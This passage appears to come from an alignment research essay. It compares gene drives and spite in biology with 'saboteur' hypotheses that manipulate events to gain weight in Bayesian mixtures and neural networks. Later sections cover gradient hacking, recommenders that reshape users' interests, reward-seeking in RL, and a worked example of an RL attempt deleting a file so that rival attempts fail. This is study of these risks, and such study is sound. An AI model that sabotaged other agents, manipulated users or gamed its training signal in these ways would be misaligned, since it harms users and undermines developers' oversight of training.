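One population escaped in a different way, by accumulating females with an extra Y chromosome (XXY). About 4% of these females' eggs carried two X chromosomes. A Y-bearing sperm that fertilises such an egg produces another XXY female, so males that passed on only Y chromosomes could still have daughters. Lyttle's simulations predicted that this would stabilise a population at about 60% males. They also showed that strong drive could cause extinction before suppressors accumulated.

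Evidence from outside the laboratory is much rarer. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* cites a crash in a wild population of the fly *Drosophila neotestacea* in Washington State, where a driving X chromosome had left only females.

### Bayes' rule as natural selection

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently found the match between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation that Shalizi described in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. If type $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of a population and has fitness $f_i$, its share in the next generation is

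$$s_i'=s_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f},\qquad \bar f=\sum_j s_j f_j.$$

Bayes' rule changes the weights of hypotheses in the same way that selection changes the shares of genes, with probability in place of fitness. One generation in Hamilton's model doubles the odds of the favored gene, just as observing an event doubles the odds of a hypothesis that gave it twice the probability its rivals did.

In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Iacovacci shows that each generation multiplies a population's size by its average fitness. In a mixture, the corresponding product of all the $m(x)$ is the probability the mixture gave to the whole sequence of events. Its total log loss is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which the corresponding population has shrunk. A mixture that correctly gives an event a 1% chance corresponds to a population that shrinks by about 5% a round. If a saboteur raises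 the chance to 50%, the population halves every round. A species would soon die out at that rate, but Bayes' rule keeps only the relative weights of the hypotheses, so a mixture can go on forecasting badly forever.

Iacovacci also derives a form of Fisher's theorem. If each type's fitness is constant and there is no mutation, average fitness changes by $\mathrm{Var}(f)/\bar f$ per generation, which is never negative. So selection can lower average fitness only if the fitness of some types changes as others spread. This happens in Hamilton's model, where every male's chances of reproducing fall as the mutant reduces the number of females.

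A Bayesian hypothesis normally doesn't affect how well the others predict, so Harper and *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) both treat Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation. A saboteur that gets more attention as its weight grows is an exception.

A saboteur's spread makes a mixture's forecasts worse only if the saboteur's influence grows with its weight, as in Hamilton's model. If people read its messages whatever its weight, all the damage is done in the first round. In the 50% example, the mixture's expected loss then falls from 2.11 nats to 0.69 as the saboteur gains weight, so selection improves the forecasts.

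Bayes' rule has no mutation or recombination. Iacovacci notes that the replicator equation with mutation matches the step in which a learner allows for the possibility that the right hypothesis has changed since the last event. Learners that can switch between hypotheses include this step, but an ordinary mixture doesn't.

Recombination makes distorters harder to assemble, because a chromosome that inherits the poison without the antidote disables the sperm that carry it. Presgraves and colleagues explain that a distorter made of two separate genes cannot spread if animals inherit them independently. In *t*, reversed stretches of chromosome hold the parts together. A saboteur also needs two parts, a message that causes an event and a forecast of that event. A mixture never breaks up its hypotheses, so it can't separate the two.

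### Why extinction is rare

When a driving Y makes females scarce, parents who produce daughters have an advantage, so a gene elsewhere in the genome that blocks the driving Y spreads. Hamilton suggested that such suppression might help explain why the Y chromosome is so often inactive. In the fly *Drosophila simulans*, a rearranged copy of one driving X gene produces small RNA molecules that silence the original.

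*t* is more than a million years old, but Presgraves and colleagues know of no established suppressor for it. Lindholm and colleagues did find that when the mother also carried *t*, 78.6% of pups inherited it instead of the expected 90.7%. They thought eggs might favour normal sperm.

A suppressor gains because it occupies a different place in the genome from the gene it suppresses. Hypotheses in a mixture all compete for the same total weight, like versions of a single gene. Suppose one of them wrote a message telling people to ignore the saboteur, and this brought the event's probability back to 1% while the saboteur still forecast 50%. Every hypothesis that forecast 1% would then gain 0.64 nats a round on the saboteur. The hypothesis that wrote the warning would gain nothing on the other honest ones, so Bayes' rule wouldn't select for or against warnings.

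Harm to carriers also limits distorters. *t* does more harm as it becomes common, because more embryos get two copies, and this can hold it at an intermediate frequency. Weak distorters are also less dangerous. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* reproduced Hamilton's extinction with a driving X that entered every working sperm, and found that weaker drive need not cause extinction.

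In a mixture, a hypothesis is penalized only for worse forecasts. When manipulation makes a saboteur's forecasts less accurate, free riders can gain weight relative to it. But writing a message carries no such penalty, and a saboteur's forecasts do not become less accurate as its weight grows, so nothing in the update keeps a successful saboteur at an intermediate weight.

A distorter may wipe out one group without spreading to the rest. Hamilton expected this where animals mate mainly with their neighbours. A driving Y would make the local population collapse, and immigrants without it would fill the empty space. Yudkowsky repeats a speculation that such selection between groups has kept the mouse distorter he describes rare, and adds that if mice could fly, they would mix into a single population and die out. A driving Y could cause that extinction, but a lethal form of *t* could not, because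 embryos with two copies die and so it can never replace the normal chromosome.

A single mixture has only one world, so selection between groups would require someone to run many predictors in separate places and copy the most accurate ones. This would remove saboteurs that make events hard to forecast, but it could still favour saboteurs that make a harmful event certain.

### Spite and the number of rivals

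*Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution* (2018) defines spite as accepting a cost in order to impose a larger cost on someone else. Suppose one of $N$ otherwise equal animals gives up an amount $c$ of its own fitness to lower one rival's by $b$. The rivals' average falls by only $b/(N-1)$, so the spiteful animal gains on them only if

$$c<\frac{b}{N-1}.$$

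A spiteful individual with a single rival can gain an advantage even if it loses almost as much as the harm it does. With 100 rivals, it can lose only 1% of that harm before the advantage disappears, and the other 99 benefit without losing anything. In the model in *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), spite also becomes rarer in larger populations when selection is strong.

The standard replicator equation rules out spite, according to a paper by Morgan and Steiglitz that *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) quotes. They proposed a version in which selection depends on local outcomes. If $g_{ij}$ is what type $i$ earns against type $j$, the shares change at the rate

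$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=s_i\sum_j (g_{ij}-g_{ji})\,s_j.$$

Taking a point from an opponent now helps as much as earning one.

Segregation distortion works even when the distorter is rare because the sperm of one male mainly compete with each other. If a female mates with several males, the others become bystanders. Suppose a carrier disables half his sperm, and $k$ other males each contribute as many sperm as he originally had. Disabling his normal sperm then multiplies the distorter's share of the offspring by

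$$\frac{k+1}{k+\frac12}.$$

This factor is 2 with no other males, 1.33 with one, and 1.05 with nine. The carrier's other genes are at a disadvantage, and most of the benefit goes to the other males.

Mating by females with more than one male may help explain why *t*, a natural gene drive in mice, is rarer than its transmission rate suggests. Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, note that males with distorters, genes that bias transmission in their own favor, often do worse in sperm competition. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* links multiple mating to the decline of *t* in a wild population. Runge and Lindholm also found that mice with *t* were more likely to leave their population. Leaving could take them away from crowded places where females mate with more males, but in the experiments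 their tendency to leave did not depend on local density.

Discrediting a single hypothesis in a mixture also raises the weight of every other hypothesis. If the discredited hypothesis loses all its weight, the others all rise by the same factor, so none of them gains on the rest. That factor is only 1.01 if the discredited hypothesis had 1% of the weight, and 2 if it had half.

A surprising event, by contrast, harms every hypothesis that failed to predict it. The saboteur's gain depends on its rivals' combined forecast, however many rivals there are. The *Spok* genes of the fungus *Podospora* work similarly, producing a poison that reaches all the developing spores and an antidote that stays inside the spores with the gene. Fission yeast has similar genes, and some of its strains have versions that make only the antidote. These antidote-only versions resemble the imitators that make a saboteur's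 forecast without writing its message.

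## Competing parts inside a neural network

Selection changes how common a gene or hypothesis is without changing the gene or hypothesis itself. Most neural networks have no such fixed competitors. Training adjusts a single set of parameters and can alter any part of the network at any step. Demski warned that his argument about competing hypotheses might not apply to this kind of learner.

### What gradient descent gives credit for

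After each batch of examples, gradient descent moves each parameter $\theta$ a little way in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The derivative includes only the effects that the training program recorded on its way from the parameters to the loss.

Suppose a network answers two questions in a row, and its first answer, $\theta$, makes the second question easier. The first loss is $1+\theta^2$ and the second is $1-\theta$, for $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The total is lowest, at 1.75, when $\theta=\tfrac12$. But the training program treats the second question as data and has no record that $\theta$ influenced it. It therefore computes only the derivative of the first loss, $2\theta$, and moves $\theta$ to 0, where the total is 2.

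For the same reason, training would not credit a message in the diagnostic logs if the message affected the loss only through its readers. Training would strengthen or weaken the parameters for writing effective messages only by accident. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner acts as if it would not. They warn that changing the training method can reveal such an incentive.

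Demski gave an example in which an uncredited influence leads to endless drift. The program computes the gradient as if the loss depended only on the network's output $X$, but the loss also depends on the gap between $X$ and an internal value $Y$. When $X$ is high, the gap narrows. The narrow gap then lowers $X$, the low $X$ widens the gap, and the wide gap raises $X$ again. Demski called the example extremely artificial, but used it to show that such a network need not reduce its loss, or optimise anything at all.

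The example seems to need one more ingredient. With a single output for a single question, and very small steps, every update moves the parameters forwards or backwards along one curve, so they cannot go in circles. They can if training adjusts two quantities separately. Let $X$ be the output and $G$ the gap, both measured from their middle values, and suppose training moves them at the rates

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=G,\qquad \frac{dG}{dt}=-X.$$

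Then $X^2+G^2$ never changes, and the pair moves around a circle forever. With steps of finite size, the pair spirals outward, and at a step size of 0.1 its distance from the center grows by 64% in 100 steps. Gradient descent on the complete loss couldn't circle like this, because each small enough step lowers the loss until the gradient is zero, so the parameters never return to an earlier position.

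### Lottery tickets

Demski connected mixtures to neural networks through the lottery ticket hypothesis. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that a large untrained network often contains a much smaller one that could learn the task about as well by itself, if it started from the same initial values. In the analogy, the smaller networks are lottery tickets, and a few of them win. In 2020 some alignment researchers went further and suggested that a network might work like a collection of hypotheses. Demski imagined the subnetworks competing for control of the network. The original finding doesn't establish either idea, since a subnetwork that could learn alone doesn't necessarily make its own forecasts inside the larger network.

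One reader found this competition hard to imagine, arguing that gradient descent should remove neurons that pass on bad input and that it wasn't clear where the tickets were. Demski replied with a simplified network whose second-to-last layer has one neuron for each ticket. Training adjusts how much attention each neuron gets but barely changes the tickets themselves. A malign ticket might sometimes pass on bad input as part of a manipulation. Training would then reduce the attention it gets, but it could regain that attention in other rounds, partly by steering events towards situations that the other tickets predict badly. Demski agreed that none of this applies to a fixed training set with no opportunities for manipulation. He had in mind networks that keep learning while people use them.

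A calculation shows how much depends on the assumption that the tickets don't change. Let $h_i$ be ticket $i$'s output, $a_i$ the weight on it, and $m=\sum_i a_i h_i$ the network's forecast. Under squared error, an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1 changes the weight by

$$\Delta a_i=2\eta\,(y-m)\,h_i.$$

Training adjusts the weight of each ticket, or subnetwork, according to the error of the whole network, whereas Bayes' rule compares each hypothesis's own forecast with the mixture's. Suppose two tickets, each with a weight of one half, give an event probabilities of 1 and 0.8, and the event happens. The network's forecast was 0.9, which was too low, so training raises both weights. Bayes' rule would have lowered the second weight, because 0.8 is below the mixture's 0.9.

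Suppose the saboteur raises the chance of a 1% event to 50%. It forecasts 50% and has a weight of 0.01, while one honest ticket forecasts 1% and has a weight of 0.99. If training adjusts only the weights, the network's forecast rises to 50%, and the saboteur ends up supplying 98% of that forecast. This is close to what happens in a Bayesian mixture.

But gradient descent also adjusts the honest ticket's output, by $2\eta(y-m)a_i$. Because that ticket has a large weight, its forecasts rise quickly. If its output and the weights have the same learning rate, the saboteur supplies only about 19% of the forecast by the time the forecast reaches 50%. The average gradient is then zero, so the saboteur's share stops growing. The other parts of a network can learn to expect the events a saboteur causes, whereas a saboteur can take over a Bayesian mixture because its rivals can't learn this.

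Theorists have also proposed that a model might deliberately influence its own gradients. The main reason to doubt this is that gradient descent would also adjust the parameters that implement the scheme.

A side channel inside a network could also exist without human readers. Another commenter described active learning, in which a learner picks its own next training examples, often the ones it is most uncertain about. Subnetworks might then compete to get examples they do well on. They would be influencing the data, so the objection about fixed training sets would not apply.

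### Hills that steer the descent

*Tessellating Hills*, a LessWrong post from 2020 by a user called DaemonicSigil, describes a way for patterns to reinforce themselves under gradient descent without any rival hypotheses. The loss is

$$L(x)=-x_0+\varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j\,s_j(x),$$

where each $s_j$ is a sum of a few random sine waves and $\varepsilon$ is small. The first term rewards increasing $x_0$. The second covers the landscape with repeating hills, and the larger $x_j$ gets, the taller pattern $j$ becomes. If the ridges of a pattern happen to deflect the descent towards larger $x_j$, the pattern grows and deflects the descent more strongly. In the simulation, $x_0$ rose steadily at first. Then some of the other coordinates grew, and eventually the descent got stuck.

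The formula explains why this takes time. The slope of the loss in the direction of $x_0$ is

$$-1+\varepsilon\sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_0},$$

and the descent can stop only where this is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and no pattern has a slope above 1, the sizes of the other coordinates must add up to at least 100. Near the starting point there is nowhere to get stuck, so the descent builds the trap itself.

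This falls short of sabotage because the loss never rises, apart from small random jolts, and the loss landscape doesn't change in response to anything the learner does. DaemonicSigil also built the self-reinforcement into the formula by multiplying each pattern by its own coordinate. A network with billions of parameters may not have this structure, and it has many more ways around a hill in the landscape.

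### Do networks behave like mixtures of strategies?

The best evidence that networks contain a mixture comes from their outputs. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on sequences drawn from many related tasks. They compared the networks with two ideal Bayesian predictors. One assumes that each new task appeared in the training data, and the other allows for any task of the same general kind. A weighted average of the two matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly throughout training. The weights depended on how well each strategy explained the data and how complex it was, much as in a mixture whose prior favours short programs.

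This shows that a network can act like a mixture, but not that it contains two separate predictors. The networks also could not influence their data, so neither strategy could gain weight by changing the data.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning. Training could direct different problems to different strategies from the model's earlier training data, rather than settling on one strategy for everything. Choosing among strategies sometimes raised performance more than improving them did. A Bayesian mixture, by contrast, gives each hypothesis a single weight for all questions. If a network can give a strategy influence only on the problems it handles well, a saboteur that succeeds on one kind of event need not gain influence over other kinds.

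Another line of theory puts weights on whole networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) considers a generalised posterior, a Bayesian-style distribution over the policies a network could follow. In the usual form of this theory, the log-weight of a kind of policy after $n$ samples is roughly

$$-(n\times\text{regret}+\lambda\ln n).$$

Here regret measures how far the policy falls short of the best one, and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple policy has regret 0.10 and $\lambda=5$, and a complex one has regret 0.02 and $\lambda=20$. The simple policy has more weight until $n$ reaches about 1,350. The theory predicts that training moves from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones. In a small grid world, regret fell in sharp steps as complexity rose. But a training run follows only one network at a time, so the theory describes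 which networks training tends to find and doesn't imply competition inside them.

Researchers still ask where the tickets are, but they now often talk about circuits, groups of connected units that carry out a particular computation. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started from a Darwinian picture in which circuits are the units of selection, but came to think that this picture assumed the hardest part. The picture's predictions vary greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and as its environment.

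*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Training favours a pattern to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be selected, though an implicit prior also affects which patterns become common. The definition covers patterns that gain influence by tampering with their training data as well as patterns that do the task. Betley (2026) suggests in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that describing models this way could give alignment research a better language.

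In this model, a pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions would change without it, and this is the closest equivalent to a weight in a mixture. Unlike mixture weights, influences don't have to add up to 1. If two patterns would each produce the same action, removing either one changes nothing, so each has no influence by this measure even though together they determine the action.

### Selecting among whole learners

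Even if a network contains no competitors, an outer loop can make networks compete with one another. Selection among mutated copies of a network is close to gradient descent when the mutations are very small, but only if each copy's score depends on its own parameters alone. That condition did not hold in the tests by Krueger and colleagues, where a learner's score also depended on its past actions. In those tests, population-based training often produced learners that invested in the future.

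The outer loop may cause cooperation because it works over a longer period than the learners do. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised a learner's total reward over its last $T$ steps. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma appeared only when $T$ was more than 1, as this explanation predicts.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every single step, because a learner's current policy is correlated with its previous move. In a population of five agents that always cooperate, each earns 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½, and population-based training copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy earns ½, but the original faces its own earlier defection and earns −½, so the copy replaces it. Krueger and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which defectors replace each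 other without spreading.

Under the test's rewards, the defectors should do even worse. Copying changes an agent's parameters but not its environment, so in the third round both defectors face earlier defections and earn −½, while the three cooperators still earn 0. The loop then starts to replace defectors with cooperators. So selecting only on the latest reward favours agents whose earlier behaviour made that reward possible.

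The same correlation also led Q-learning to cooperate, but less reliably. It settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs, and only after the researchers had given it an artificial memory of defection turning out badly and started it in the favourable state. Without that start, it always learned to defect. When the researchers rotated the agents among environments, a method they call context swapping, none ended up mostly cooperating.

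In a less abstract test, on news recommendation, a small network predicted which of ten types of article each of ten types of user would click. Showing an article on a topic made that type of user more interested in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A recommender could therefore raise its accuracy by changing users' interests or by keeping only the predictable users. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated.

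Population-based training, with 20 learners and a selection step every ten rounds, made the recommenders accurate sooner than ordinary training did. It also caused larger changes in users' interests and faster changes in who used the service. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Less accurate ones changed their users less than ordinarily trained recommenders did. This fits the earlier point that a manipulator must first predict well, although the users' reactions were built into the simulation.

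Context swapping failed here because the copies of the environment drifted apart. A learner that moved to a new copy met different users, for whom its previous strategy might be wrong. Swapping mainly slowed ordinary training and did little to reduce the changes in users under population-based training.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes similar selection among current AI agents. Developers run many instances of a model and carry the successful ones into the next round, and customers give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. Selection by customers resembles the population without rotation, because if an instance can make a customer's next job easier, it also gets that job and the credit for doing it.

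### Why traits spread during reinforcement learning

Selection of this kind can be fast. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task show some trait, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If the next generation copies only the successful attempts, the trait's share rises to 11.8%. Its odds grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, so about half the attempts show it after about 12 rounds. The trait can spread without causing the successes, as long as it keeps occurring alongside whatever does.

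Reinforcement learning by gradient descent behaves differently when a trait is rare. In the simplest case, a model chooses behaviour $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, proportional to $e^{\theta_k}$, and earns reward $r_k$. Moving each parameter along the gradient of the average reward $\bar r$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta_k}{dt}=\pi_k\,(r_k-\bar r).$$

The factor $\pi_k$ appears because the model can learn about a behaviour only by trying it. With two behaviours whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the log-odds of the better one rise at rate $2\pi(1-\pi)\Delta$, where $\pi$ is the current probability of the better behaviour, compared with a constant rate $\Delta$ in the replicator equation. The table gives the time to reach even odds under each dynamic, in units of $1/\Delta$.

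| Starting probability of the better behaviour | Replicator equation | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | about 5,000 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

A saboteur with a tiny prior faces a similar delay if people pay attention to it in proportion to its weight. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such a process rich-get-richer, and uses it to examine how a model's starting point changes the effect of reinforcement learning. The formula is exact only if each behaviour has its own parameter. In a real network, behaviours share parameters, so training on one can make another more common.

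Sharing may give an advantage to strategies that work in many environments. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking (reasoning about how to get a high reward) over habits that earn high rewards without such reasoning. In this model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is diverse enough. Plotting the diversity needed against the starting probability of reward-seeking on logarithmic axes gives nearly a straight line.

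The equation above leads to a boundary of this shape if every strategy has the same advantage in reward. A general strategy is updated in all $E$ environments, while a specialised habit is updated only in its own and so gets $1/E$ as many updates. Because each spreads at a rate proportional to its own probability, the general strategy becomes common first if $E$ is greater than the habit's starting probability divided by the general strategy's. If habits start at 1% and reward-seeking at 0.001%, reward-seeking needs more than 1,000 environments to become common first.

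In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to replace qualitative arguments of this sort with measurements. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training set-ups and models. If developers could identify which pressure was spreading an unwanted trait, they could change that part of the training instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards.

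The evidence that large models become reward-seekers is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The results are compatible because the two models were trained differently, but they are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

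Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations aimed at whatever gets a model selected. It argues that these motivations are far from certain to emerge, partly because some training techniques can make well-intentioned motivations almost as successful.

None of these experiments tested whether a trait can spread by making other attempts fail. Some training methods could reward this. They have a model attempt the same task several times, then strengthen each attempt in proportion to its reward minus the group's average. Suppose eight attempts share a server. If all succeed and earn 1, none has an advantage. If one deletes a file that the other seven need, it earns 1 while the others earn 0, so the average falls to ⅛ and its advantage is ⅞. Training would then make deletion more common, even though it reduces the total reward. Running each attempt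 in its own fresh copy of the server removes this incentive and prevents an attempt from making later ones easier.
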